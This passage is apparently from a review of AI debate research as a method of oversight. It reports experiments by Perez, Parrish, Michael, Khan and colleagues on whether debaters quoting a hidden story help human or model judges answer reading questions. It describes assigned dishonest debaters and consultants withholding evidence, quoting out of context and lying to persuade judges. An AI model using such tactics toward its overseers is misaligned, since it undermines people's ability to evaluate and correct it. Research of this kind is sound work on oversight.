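Perez and colleagues then replaced the judge model with people recruited online. In the first test, a reader saw the question, all the answers and one sentence that a debater had chosen to support its own answer. The test covered 100 questions from each collection, with five readers for every combination of question and answer. For comparison, other readers saw either no sentence or one that a person had picked as the best support.

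The table shows how often readers chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, true answer | RACE, false answer | DREAM, true answer | DREAM, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| A person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Search with the smaller BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Search with the larger BERT | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
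| Debater trained to predict probability | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

Readers tended to favour the answer whose debater had chosen the sentence. Across true and false answers on RACE, they chose that answer 42.0% of the time with the best debater, compared with 25% without a sentence. On DREAM, the figures were 52.3% with the best debater and 33.3% without a sentence. The programs chose sentences about as well as people did.

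Perez and colleagues stress that true answers were easier to support. The best RACE debater scored 74.6% for true answers and 31.1% for false ones. But much of that difference existed before readers saw any evidence, because they could often guess the right answer from its wording or from general knowledge. Compared with showing readers no sentence, showing them the RACE debater's choice added 22 points for true answers and 15 for false ones, so a well-chosen genuine sentence drew readers towards a false answer about two thirds as strongly as towards the true one. On DREAM, the same kind of debater added 34 points for true answers and only 8 for false ones. Selective quotation is evidently much more misleading with some texts and questions than with others.

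### Answering from a fifth of the passage

In the second test, readers saw evidence for every answer at once. Each debater contributed one sentence, and Perez and colleagues put these in the order they appeared in the passage and removed duplicates. On average, readers saw 3.3 of a passage's 18.2 sentences on RACE and 2.4 of 12.2 on DREAM, or about 20%.

| What readers saw | Accuracy on RACE | Accuracy on DREAM |
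|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Debaters searching with the smaller BERT | 69.9% | 83.8% |
| Debaters searching with the larger BERT | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Best result from any type of debater | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

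With sentences selected by the best debaters, readers were about 90% as accurate as they were with the full passage. The sentences closed 69% of the gap between unaided and full-passage accuracy on RACE, and 81% on DREAM.

A question about the causes of big fires shows why seeing all sides helped. The correct answer is carelessness, but the passage also mentions cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start by themselves. Readers who saw only one debater's sentence chose that debater's answer, while those who saw all four chose carelessness.

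The evidence that competition helped is weaker than these accuracies suggest. A program that ignored the answers and picked the sentences most similar to the question brought readers to 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. The best debater on RACE beat the program by 3.5 points, and another beat it by 4.7 on DREAM. Of the eight types of debater that Perez and colleagues tried, only the search with the smaller BERT beat the program on both collections, and its lead on RACE was 0.2 points. With 100 questions in each test, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

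Readers' accuracy also depended on how good the debaters for the false answers were. On DREAM, readers were right 83.8% of the time when the smaller BERT chose the sentences and 75.0% when the larger one did. Perez and colleagues attribute the difference to a pattern from the first test, where the larger model had found better sentences for false answers and worse ones for true answers.

The debaters in this test also could not respond to one another. They each chose a single sentence at the same time, so nobody could answer a misleading sentence by showing its context. The accuracies measure how well readers judge from one sentence per side, and they might have been higher or lower in a real exchange.

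Perez and colleagues let debaters take several turns when the judge was a model. They trained a BERT judge on short RACE passages and tested it on passages averaging 30 sentences. It scored 40.2% from the answers alone, 44.1% with the whole passage, 44.7% with random sentences and up to 50.2% with sentences the debaters chose. So a judge that handles long texts poorly can do better with selected parts. But a judge trained on passages of all lengths scored 60.0% with the full text, so the debaters' selection made up for only part of the missing training.

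### What evidence cannot convey without words

In the Yueyang Tower example, a debater allowed to argue in words could point out that Xianmei and Sanzui are the names of pavilions near the tower. The judge model answered correctly without that help once it saw all four sentences, but the passage stated the right answer outright. When the judge has to infer the answer, debaters who can only reveal evidence cannot explain the inference.

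Debaters who can only reveal evidence also cannot object that the other side's evidence is irrelevant or contradicts something shown earlier, so the losing side can waste time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, argue that even in a very simple mathematical model of debate, debaters have reasons to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

Irving and colleagues built a second game in which people could make such objections. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. They may say anything, and each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob answers that it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, which revealing a single pixel can test. If Bob doesn't use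 his pixel to challenge a claim about a colour, he in effect admits that the claim is true, because he could have won by exposing a false one. In informal games at OpenAI the honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues published no figures.

Questions whose evidence is spread through a text are difficult for another reason. One DREAM question asks what two speakers are talking about, and the right answer is possible changes in the future. The man imagines computers that work like brains, and at one point calls this his "personal imagination". For each of the three answers, a debater found one sentence that made the larger BERT more than 99% confident in that answer, although no single line can establish the topic of a whole conversation. In Perez and colleagues' tests with people, the type of question made only a slight difference. Readers chose the best RACE debater's answer 47.0%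 of the time when a question required only matching words, and 41.9% when it required reasoning over several sentences. These figures measure how persuasive the sentences were, not how often readers were right. Perez and colleagues reported accuracy by question type only for a judge model, which gained most from the debaters' sentences on the types it had answered worst with the whole passage. The passages took only a minute or two to read, whereas a later quotes-only test used whole stories and a more capable language model as the judge.

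The researchers who repeated the pixel game suggest that arguments should help most when a judge has the evidence but lacks the time or ability to think it through. A judge with unlimited reasoning power would gain nothing from arguments, because it could work them all out from the evidence. If so, quotations may be enough when the judge's only problem is finding the right passage, and explanation matters more when the passages are hard to put together. The researchers tried to test a minimal form of argument by letting the debaters attach a one-bit symbol to each cell they revealed. Accuracy hardly changed, and the first debater seemed to use the symbols mostly to repeat the answer it had already announced.

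## Excerpts with and without arguments for readers short of time

If explanation matters most when pieces of evidence are hard to combine, arguments should help people answer difficult questions about a long story. Researchers at New York University tested this with human judges in two 2022 studies. In both, some judges saw only excerpts from a story, and others saw excerpts with written arguments.

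The experiment in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) was meant to help people reliably answer hard questions about a QuALITY story without spending the 20 minutes or so it takes to read. The debaters had read the story and the judges had no time to, so the judges' lack of time stood in for a lack of expertise. Unlike judges working with a hidden text, they could still open the story and look for the answer themselves.

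### Ninety seconds with a story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers as debaters. The writers read each story in full and argued for assigned answers, about half of them false. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Writers chose excerpts by highlighting them in the story, so every excerpt was genuine. Each time a judge picked their answer, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was true or 50 cents if it was false, because false answers are harder to defend. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, mostly science fiction stories. The debate is single-turn because the arguments for the two answers do not respond to each other.

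One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of people. The true answer is delivering them unharmed to its master, and the false answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

The writer defending the true answer quotes three exchanges. In the first, the machine that runs the ship begs a man called Kane not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased. In the second, Kane gets it to admit that its purpose could fail, and in the third it gives in and agrees to return to the Moon. The writer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer defending the false answer quotes the same plea about the masters, and a line in which someone repeats it and asks what it indicates. This writer infers that the machine has several masters and that they are probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters typically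 want their captives unharmed.

A judge who saw only these excerpts would find no mention of bounty hunters. The idea comes from the wording of the false answer, and only the written argument makes it seem plausible. The best objection is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a debater has to state this in an argument because quotations can't show it. A judge with the story open could check it by searching for "bounty". Written arguments could therefore have either helped or misled judges on this question.

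The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they had 90 seconds with the story, and 30 more to choose an answer if the time ran out. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with excerpts from both sides, or the story with both excerpts and arguments. They could click on an excerpt to go to its place in the story. Three workers judged each question under each condition, and no worker judged the same question under two conditions.

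Parrish and colleagues give exact accuracies only for groups of questions, sorted by how they had picked the false answer. Some false answers had fooled most readers in a hurry, some had seemed the most tempting to readers with unlimited time, and some had done both.

| Who found the false answer tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
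| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half the questions belong in the first row, so overall accuracy must have been about 73% with excerpts, 70% or 71% with excerpts and arguments, and between 65% and 69% with the story alone.

Excerpts raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the group of questions. Adding arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points, which Parrish and colleagues describe as no clear effect. Judges who had both still did better than judges who had only the story. Without the excerpts-only condition, the study would have seemed to show that arguments help.

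Showing excerpts from both sides without arguments is close to a quote-only debate, and adding the arguments makes it a quote-backed one, except that judges could open the source. Showing only the excerpts does not test how well people do with passages from a neutral search, because the people who chose the excerpts earned more by winning, and half of their arguments were for false answers. They also picked the excerpts to go with arguments that the excerpts-only judges never saw. A neutral search program might have found clearer passages, or might have missed the ones that rule out the false answer. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, such a program did nearly as well as the debaters, but on far shorter texts.

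### How judges used the arguments

Parrish and colleagues surveyed the workers who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition, and 91 of the 102 replied. Of these, 51 said they used the arguments, and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither description.

Workers who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate in both conditions that included them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between workers who said they read the arguments and those who said they ignored them. Careful workers may be more likely to read excerpts, so the excerpts may not have caused the higher accuracy. But if the arguments had been very useful, workers who read them should have done better than those who did not.

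Judges' times also suggest that many paid the arguments little attention. Judges took a median of 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with excerpts, and 57 with excerpts and arguments. Two arguments near the maximum length come to about 170 words, which most people need around 40 seconds to read. Adding arguments to the excerpts raised the median by only three seconds, so many judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them instead of other text.

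Judges who did read the arguments slightly favoured longer ones. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points. Arguments for true answers were not significantly longer or shorter than those for false ones, so favouring longer arguments could not help judges find the truth. Each extra excerpt also raised an answer's share, by 4.2 points when judges saw arguments and 2.8 points when they did not.

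### A second round and a reason to abstain

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they didn't address each other's points. They tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Freelance writers read the existing arguments on both sides of a question and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, with new excerpts if they wanted. The argument on the other side also received a counter-argument.

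In the alien ship debate's counter-argument for the false answer, the writer calls the opposing case deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, says the ship was a trap, quotes "like rabbits in a snare", and repeats that the masters are probably bounty hunters. In the counter-argument for the true answer, the writer again points out that the story mentions no bounty hunters, then quotes the machine telling the passengers that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This line, which the first-round writer had not used, comes close to settling the question. The second round would probably have helped a judge here, but much of the help comes from the better excerpt.

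Parrish and colleagues recruited 32 judges for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They answered once after the first round and again after the counter-arguments. They also judged questions with the story and excerpts but no arguments. The researchers left out the story-only condition because the earlier study had already found that excerpts help.

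Judges answered on a slider with seven positions. The middle meant abstaining, and the three on each side meant low, medium and high confidence in that side's answer. Partway through, the researchers changed the bonus for each position. The figures below are in cents.

| Bonus scale | Right, high | Right, medium | Right, low | Abstain | Wrong, low | Wrong, medium | Wrong, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
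| First | +60 | +45 | +30 | +15 | −5 | −30 | −60 |
| Second | +45 | +40 | +35 | +20 | −17 | −33 | −55 |

Under the first scale, a judge who is 65% sure of an answer does best by choosing medium confidence, which earns $0.65 \times 45 - 0.35 \times 30 = 18.75$ cents on average, against 15 for abstaining. Under the second scale, the same judge does best by abstaining, which earns 20 cents, because the best available answer, one with low confidence, earns $0.65 \times 35 - 0.35 \times 17 = 16.8$ cents on average. The researchers meant the first scale to make judges abstain when they were less than 60% sure, and the second when they were less than 75% sure.

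The researchers made the change because judges had been more confident than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. So the researchers also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and that nobody would lose their place for abstaining often.

| Bonus scale and stage | Excerpts only: right | Wrong | Abstained | With arguments: right | Wrong | Abstained |
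|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale, first round | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| First scale, after counter-arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Second scale, first round | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Second scale, after counter-arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the first bonus scale, judges gave slightly fewer right answers when they saw arguments, and counter-arguments did not close the gap. Excluding abstentions, 81% of answers were right with excerpts only and 78% with arguments. Under the second scale, 82% or 83% were right with or without arguments. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the bonus scale on judges' accuracy.

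They nevertheless conclude that debate may harm accuracy when judges have little reason to abstain. The figures don't support that conclusion, because the difference could be due to chance. With only 16 judges, the study could also have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely because judges with arguments did no better in any of the four comparisons of accuracy.

Under the second scale, judges abstained less after the counter-arguments. The share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points with arguments and by 3.4 without them, while the share of wrong answers stayed about the same. Since the improvement was almost as large without arguments, it probably came mainly from something else, such as a second look at the question.

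### Possible reasons why arguments did not help

Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers rated the arguments and counter-arguments about four of the stories on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could not think of a better one. The averages were between 7.1 and 7.9, slightly higher for the true answers. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for true answers and 85% of those for false answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut.

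The second study makes it less likely that the arguments failed because they were independent of each other. The single-turn result fits the earlier worked example, where the gain came from replies to misleading quotations. The two-turn result fits only if the replies failed to expose misleading excerpts, or if judges failed to recognise when they had.

One reply per side is still much more limited than a full debate. Writers knew nobody would answer a false claim in a counter-argument, and judges could not ask about anything they found unclear. Michael and colleagues think both limits may have mattered. When a debate can always go on for another round, debaters have to expect a challenge to whatever they say.

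Lack of time probably does not fully explain why the arguments failed to help judges. In pilots for the single-turn study, the researchers gave judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. The small improvement with more time came mostly when judges had only the story, so they did not seem to need more time to read the arguments. The researchers note that judges may have rushed even when they had two minutes. But judges in the second study had five minutes, enough to read everything the debaters had written, and the arguments still did not help.

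Michael and colleagues also suggest that judges who can skim the story may learn enough from it to give the debaters little attention. Judges had room to improve, since Bowman puts the accuracy of readers without a time limit at about 90%. The excerpts also helped even though judges had access to the story. Perhaps they clicked on an excerpt to find the right scene and then read around it. An argument would add little for a judge who could do that, but might matter more if the judge could see only the excerpt.

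Neither study can settle this, because the judges in both main experiments had access to the story. In later debates at the same university, the judges could not read the story, but they could also question the debaters, and the debates could run for more rounds, so any of these changes could explain a different result.

Some of the questions may also be poor subjects for debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when one answer was plainly false, its defender was at a disadvantage and had to lie or quote out of context. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides were more evenly matched, and sometimes both answers were defensible.

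The single-turn study's published example is a question of this kind, asking what shows the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The true answer is that he does not realise he would count as a celebrity in a bar called the Kudos Room. The false answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. To support it, the writer quotes lines in which Si does not share other people's standards of living and would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch. A reader could find humility in either scene, so quoting one scene does not refute a claim about the other.

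Beth Barnes, commenting on Bowman's post, reported similar trouble in her tests with long texts. People often could not say what in a story had made them see an implied meaning, so they could not defend it in a debate. Christiano was more hopeful in the same discussion, and strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle the QuALITY questions, although they might need to be quite complicated. After the two-turn result, Bowman wrote that his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with such tight limits on time and discussion.

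## Human debaters quoting a story the judge cannot read

The New York University group lifted both limits in its next experiment, and also stopped letting judges read the story. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran between February and August 2023, a judge could question the debaters and prolong the exchange, but could read only what they wrote and quoted. These judges picked the true answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

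### How a debate ran

Before any argument, the judge read the question and the two answers and gave the probability that each answer was correct. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, then took turns with the judge. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which a debater could use up to 250 for verified quotes. The judge could comment, ask questions or demand a passage from the story, and updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge then either asked for another round or ended the debate, with those probabilities as the verdict.

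Judges were allowed to ask questions because of problems in the pilots. When judges could not interrupt, debaters repeated the same points, judges stayed confused about basic facts, and correct-side debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how clear their case was. The software also withheld each speech until both debaters had finished, since incorrect-side debaters often took longer and the delay could have revealed which side they were on.

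Judges received a logarithmic score, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who is 90% sure can expect a score of −0.47 and one who is 92% sure can expect −0.40, so another round is worthwhile even if it adds only two percentage points of confidence. A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave their answer. Debaters lost no points for length, because a deduction would have given a losing debater a reason to lose quickly. The scores determined places on a leaderboard and did not affect judges' pay.

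Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal reasoning.

### One misleading quotation, with and without an opponent

In one of the stories, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. The question is why he does it. The true answer is that he wants to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the false answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," so a debater defending the false answer can quote a real line from the story that almost states it.

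In the debate on this question, the debater for the false answer opened with that line, and the judge put 70% on the false answer. The debater for the true answer had quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest, in which they blame "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The judge asked whether this meant Pashkov. The debater quoted Pashkov calling himself short and fat, then quoted the sentence in which he leaves in a stolen car an invoice taken from the Cubans, and pointed out that all this happens after the sale. The judge asked for two extra rounds, finished at 99% for the true answer, and scored $\log_2 0.99 - 0.10 = -0.11$.

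In the consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the false answer and kept returning to the line about disturbances. When the judge asked what the other side would cite, the consultant mentioned the arrest but not the planted invoice or the Cubans' complaint. The judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500. After eleven rounds the judge wrote that the consultant might be hiding evidence, but still put 60% on the false answer. The score was $\log_2 0.4 - 0.50 = -1.82$. The judge would have scored −1 by stopping at the start with 50% on each answer.

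Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the difference, so they show how an opponent can help but not how often one does.

### Accuracy in the four conditions

Michael and colleagues' 413 sessions also included debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, argued. All the judges were human. The table gives the characters per round for both debaters combined.

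| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Rounds | New quotation per round | All text per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 1,319 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 1,004 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 1,188 characters |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 926 characters |

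The difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one.

Some questions had faulty answer keys, so even a judge who had read the story would not have scored 100%. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the official answers. Debate recovered 80% of the gap between unaided judges' accuracy and this ceiling if they would have scored 50%, as the judges' opening probabilities suggest. It recovered 74% if they would have scored 60%, as unaided judges did on Khan and colleagues' similar questions.

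The consultancy average combines very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. A judge who learnt nothing would be wrong half the time, but this judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, so a consultant who refused to give evidence would have looked dishonest.

Judges' confidence was less reliable than their choices. In human debates, they were right in 88% of the cases where they claimed to be at least 95% sure. The scoring rule penalizes such overconfidence heavily. A judge who always reports 99% and is right 88% of the time averages about −0.81, before any penalty for extra rounds. The average score in human debates was −0.89, only a little better than the −1 for declaring ignorance at the start, and the other three conditions averaged below −1. Calibration was still best in human debate, where the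 average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points, compared with 16 or 17 in the other conditions.

### More quotation and worse verdicts

Consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story to judges, and pairs of debaters revealed 3.5%, because consultants quoted more per round and their sessions lasted longer. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 2,600 characters of the debaters' own words in a typical debate and 2,400 of the consultant's in a typical consultancy. Debate judges were right more often, although they read about the same amount of argument and 61% as much quotation.

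Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent present makes a debater's unquoted claims more believable. Suppose a debater says that Tomas is Ines's brother. The opponent has read the story and would gain by denying this if it were false, so if the opponent doesn't object, the judge can accept it without a quotation. A consultant has no opponent, so the consultant has to quote a line to prove the same claim.

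This fits the theory that a judge can learn from a claim because an opponent could have refuted it, but the study did not test that theory directly. Consultants might also quote more for other reasons. In the researchers' regular feedback sessions, judges were advised to press consultants for a lot of evidence. Judges also kept going when they were unsure, so hard questions would have produced long sessions with many quotations. Nobody judged a debate without quotations, or quotations without a debate, so it is unclear from the figures how much the verified quotes contributed to the 84%.

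Judges saw only a small share of the story, so they were not simply reconstructing it from excerpts. Michael and colleagues find this promising for questions about much larger bodies of text, which no judge could read. They also note that their debaters could settle most questions with a few claims and short passages. Some knowledge, such as a specialist's intuition, comes from many examples at once, and nobody may be able to point to a passage that proves it.

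Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in these debates. Unlike in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, debaters could quote a source and judges could ask questions.

### Getting a hidden passage out of a consultant

A judge in a consultancy had no opponent to supply missing context, so they had to ask for passages without knowing what the story contained. In feedback sessions, judges learnt to ask for the text around a quotation and for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not covered. They also learnt to argue for the other answer themselves, though a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained nothing to support their case.

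One judge found the true answer by looking for gaps in the consultant's quotations. In the story, "Muck Man", doctors alter convicts' bodies for work on other planets, turning them into "changelings". The judge had to decide the main benefit of becoming one. The consultant defended the false answer, superhuman powers, and after five rounds the judge thought it 75% likely to be correct. Each quotation carried numbers showing its position in the story, so the judge could see where text was missing and ask for it. The consultant supplied the words on either side of a seven-word gap. The judge insisted on the rest, which read "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". An earlier quotation had described a law that shortened the sentences of convicts who agreed to become changelings. Together, the two quotations persuaded the judge that people did so to leave prison sooner. After nine rounds,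 the judge gave the true answer a 90% probability.

Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical. A judge who has to find the evidence this way needs patience and some luck, and would be less likely to succeed with a longer source or a more skilful consultant.

### Why judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the reasons. A session could have several. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

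| Reason for the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Correct-side debater or consultant did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the true answer | 20% | 38% |
| Judge followed a false intuition that the other side encouraged | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
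| No reply to the opponent's points | 0% | 21% |
| Faulty question or answer | 4% | 13% |

The most common failure in each format involved a passage that the judge never saw. In consultancies, only the consultant could have shown it to the judge, and the consultant had a reason not to. In debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer either overlooked the passage or chose weaker evidence.

Michael and colleagues expect debate errors to become rarer as debaters improve, and consultancy errors to become more common as consultants get better at hiding evidence. They acknowledge that debaters arguing for the wrong answer would improve too, so the prediction about debate needs testing. The percentages are based on 11 debates and 13 consultancies, and one category, evidence withheld by a dishonest consultant, could not apply to debates.

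A third of debate errors came from judges ending the debate too early, counting those who stopped right after changing their minds. One judge stopped after a single round and gave 70% to the false answer, reasoning that the correct-side debater's evidence came too early in the story. Neither debater had a chance to reply. Such mistakes look easy to prevent, because requiring one more round in these cases would give the opponent time to object.

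Quotations sometimes led judges to the false answer by exposing a lie by the debater defending the true one. In a debate about "Stalemate in Space", the true answer was that a character named Evelyn had fooled an officer, Perat, into trusting her. The debater defending this answer falsely claimed that another woman, not Evelyn, had shot a prisoner. The opponent quoted passages placing only Evelyn and Perat on the balcony where the shooting happened, and the judge gave the false answer a 99% probability. Michael and colleagues had not told judges to vote against a debater caught lying, but judges usually did. That habit is sensible if lies come mostly from the incorrect side, but here it led the judge to reject a true answer that had been badly defended.

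### GPT-4 in the debaters' place

GPT-4 quoted far less than people did, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. When two copies of GPT-4 debated "The Cool War", both kept quoting the line about disturbances near the United States to support opposite answers. The judge called the argument circular and ended the debate, giving the correct answer a 65% probability.

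GPT-4 was also bad at defending false answers. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies when it defended the false answer and in 74% when it defended the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell the consultant was on the wrong side when they saw a clumsy lie or a good argument for the other answer. An honest consultant gives no such signal, so the judge is left with some doubt. Michael and colleagues add that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it worse at defending false answers.

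They argue from these results that more skilful arguers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In debate, accuracy was 78% when GPT-4 argued and 84% when people did. In consultancy, it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than skill. The results are also no guide to accuracy with later AI debaters. Within a year, Khan and colleagues reported 88% accuracy for human judges of debates between AI models.

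### How solid the ten-point difference is

A p-value of 0.04 means that if debate and consultancy were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time, which is just under the usual cutoff of 5%. The reported percentages imply 130 right verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. With one fewer right verdict in the debates, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Debate's true advantage could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 20 percentage points.

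The test also assumes that the sessions were independent, but the same people judged many of them, several questions came from each story, and some questions appeared in more than one session. Michael and colleagues first checked whether verdicts on the same story varied less than verdicts overall, as they would if some stories were much easier than others. In both human conditions they varied about as much, so the choice of story probably mattered little. They then used a statistical model that allowed each judge a different level of skill. Consultancy still did worse, with roughly half the odds of a correct verdict (p = 0.0487).

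The second check was needed because accuracy varied widely between judges. Two judges, both researchers on the project, were right in all 36 human debates they judged. The other judges were right in about 80% of theirs.

Neither check fully deals with the order in which the researchers collected the data. Debates began in February, consultancies in June and GPT-4 sessions in July, and the group of participants changed in between. By June, many had months of practice at debating and judging debates and none at consultancy, which would favour debate. But consultancy judges had already learnt how these stories and questions tend to work, which would favour consultancy. The model adjusts for who judged each session, but not for who argued it or how experienced they were by then.

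The participants also knew the setting unusually well. They knew that one answer came from the question writer's key and the other was the most tempting alternative, and they reviewed their mistakes together. In one debate, about the specialties of two doctors, a debater admitted that both answers were wrong and argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. Members of the public judging an AI system's answers would lack this practice and knowledge. Six of the nineteen participants were also running the study. The software hid participants' names until a session was over, but these researchers knew whether they were judging a debate or a consultancy and which result they expected.

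### What changed after the null results of 2022

| | 2022, one turn | 2022, two turns | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | None |
| Length of the exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wants |
| Judge can question debaters | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive student debaters and researchers |
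| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers selected in a pilot | The same people who debated |
| Comparison | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | One expert with arguments and quotations |

Michael and colleagues credit the first three changes, but these happened together, and the people and the selection of questions also changed. It is therefore unclear whether a study that hid the story but kept everything else from 2022 would have found a benefit.

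The results are even harder to compare because the studies tested different things, as the last row of the table shows. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help judges who already have excerpts from both sides, and found that they don't. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts help more than one. Both findings could be true. If the 2023 judges had seen only the debaters' quotations, they might also have been right 84% of the time, or they might have been right far less often because no one had explained the plot.

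A second expert also gives the judge both a case for the other answer and replies to the first expert's case. One way to separate the effects of these is to show the judge a case for each side from experts who never see each other's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this condition double consultancy and tests it with AI models. Testing it with people would be slow, since the 2023 study took nearly a year from its first pilots to its final results.

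## AI debaters quoting a story the judge cannot read

In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judges were students and researchers who also argued in the debates and knew the material unusually well. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and hired judges who had no other part in the project. The debaters again supported their arguments with quotes from a QuALITY story that only they could read. Human judges picked the true answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with an unaided baseline of 60%.

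Khan and colleagues also compared quotations alone, arguments alone and both together, but with an AI model as the judge.

### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen drafts

In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the most capable models of late 2023, served as both debater and consultant. It wrote 16 drafts for each turn, and software checked the quotations in each. A second copy of GPT-4 Turbo then estimated how likely a judge would be to accept the answer after reading each draft. To make the drafts comparable, the researchers paired each one with the same stand-in reply, in which the opponent claimed to be right but gave no evidence. The draft with the highest estimate went into the debate, a method called best-of-16 selection.

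One published example concerns whether the narrator of a story sees a man named Ildwar Gorb as a hero. Two drafts argued that the narrator does not. They received estimates of 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first one won. The copy that rated the drafts could not see the story and did not know the right answer, so the method favours whatever looks convincing to an uninformed reader, on either side of the question. It also leaves the model unchanged, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trains the debaters.

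Both debaters received the same instructions except for the answer they had to defend. The researchers had tried giving the debater on the incorrect side advice on deception, but judges became more accurate, usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. Debates with such admissions are easy to judge, but they don't test how well judges cope with a debater determined to lie.

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words each, so a debate contained up to 900 words. A consultant could use 300 words a turn, so the overall limit was the same. Debaters had instructions to explain the story in the first round, criticise the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third.

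### Twenty-one paid judges

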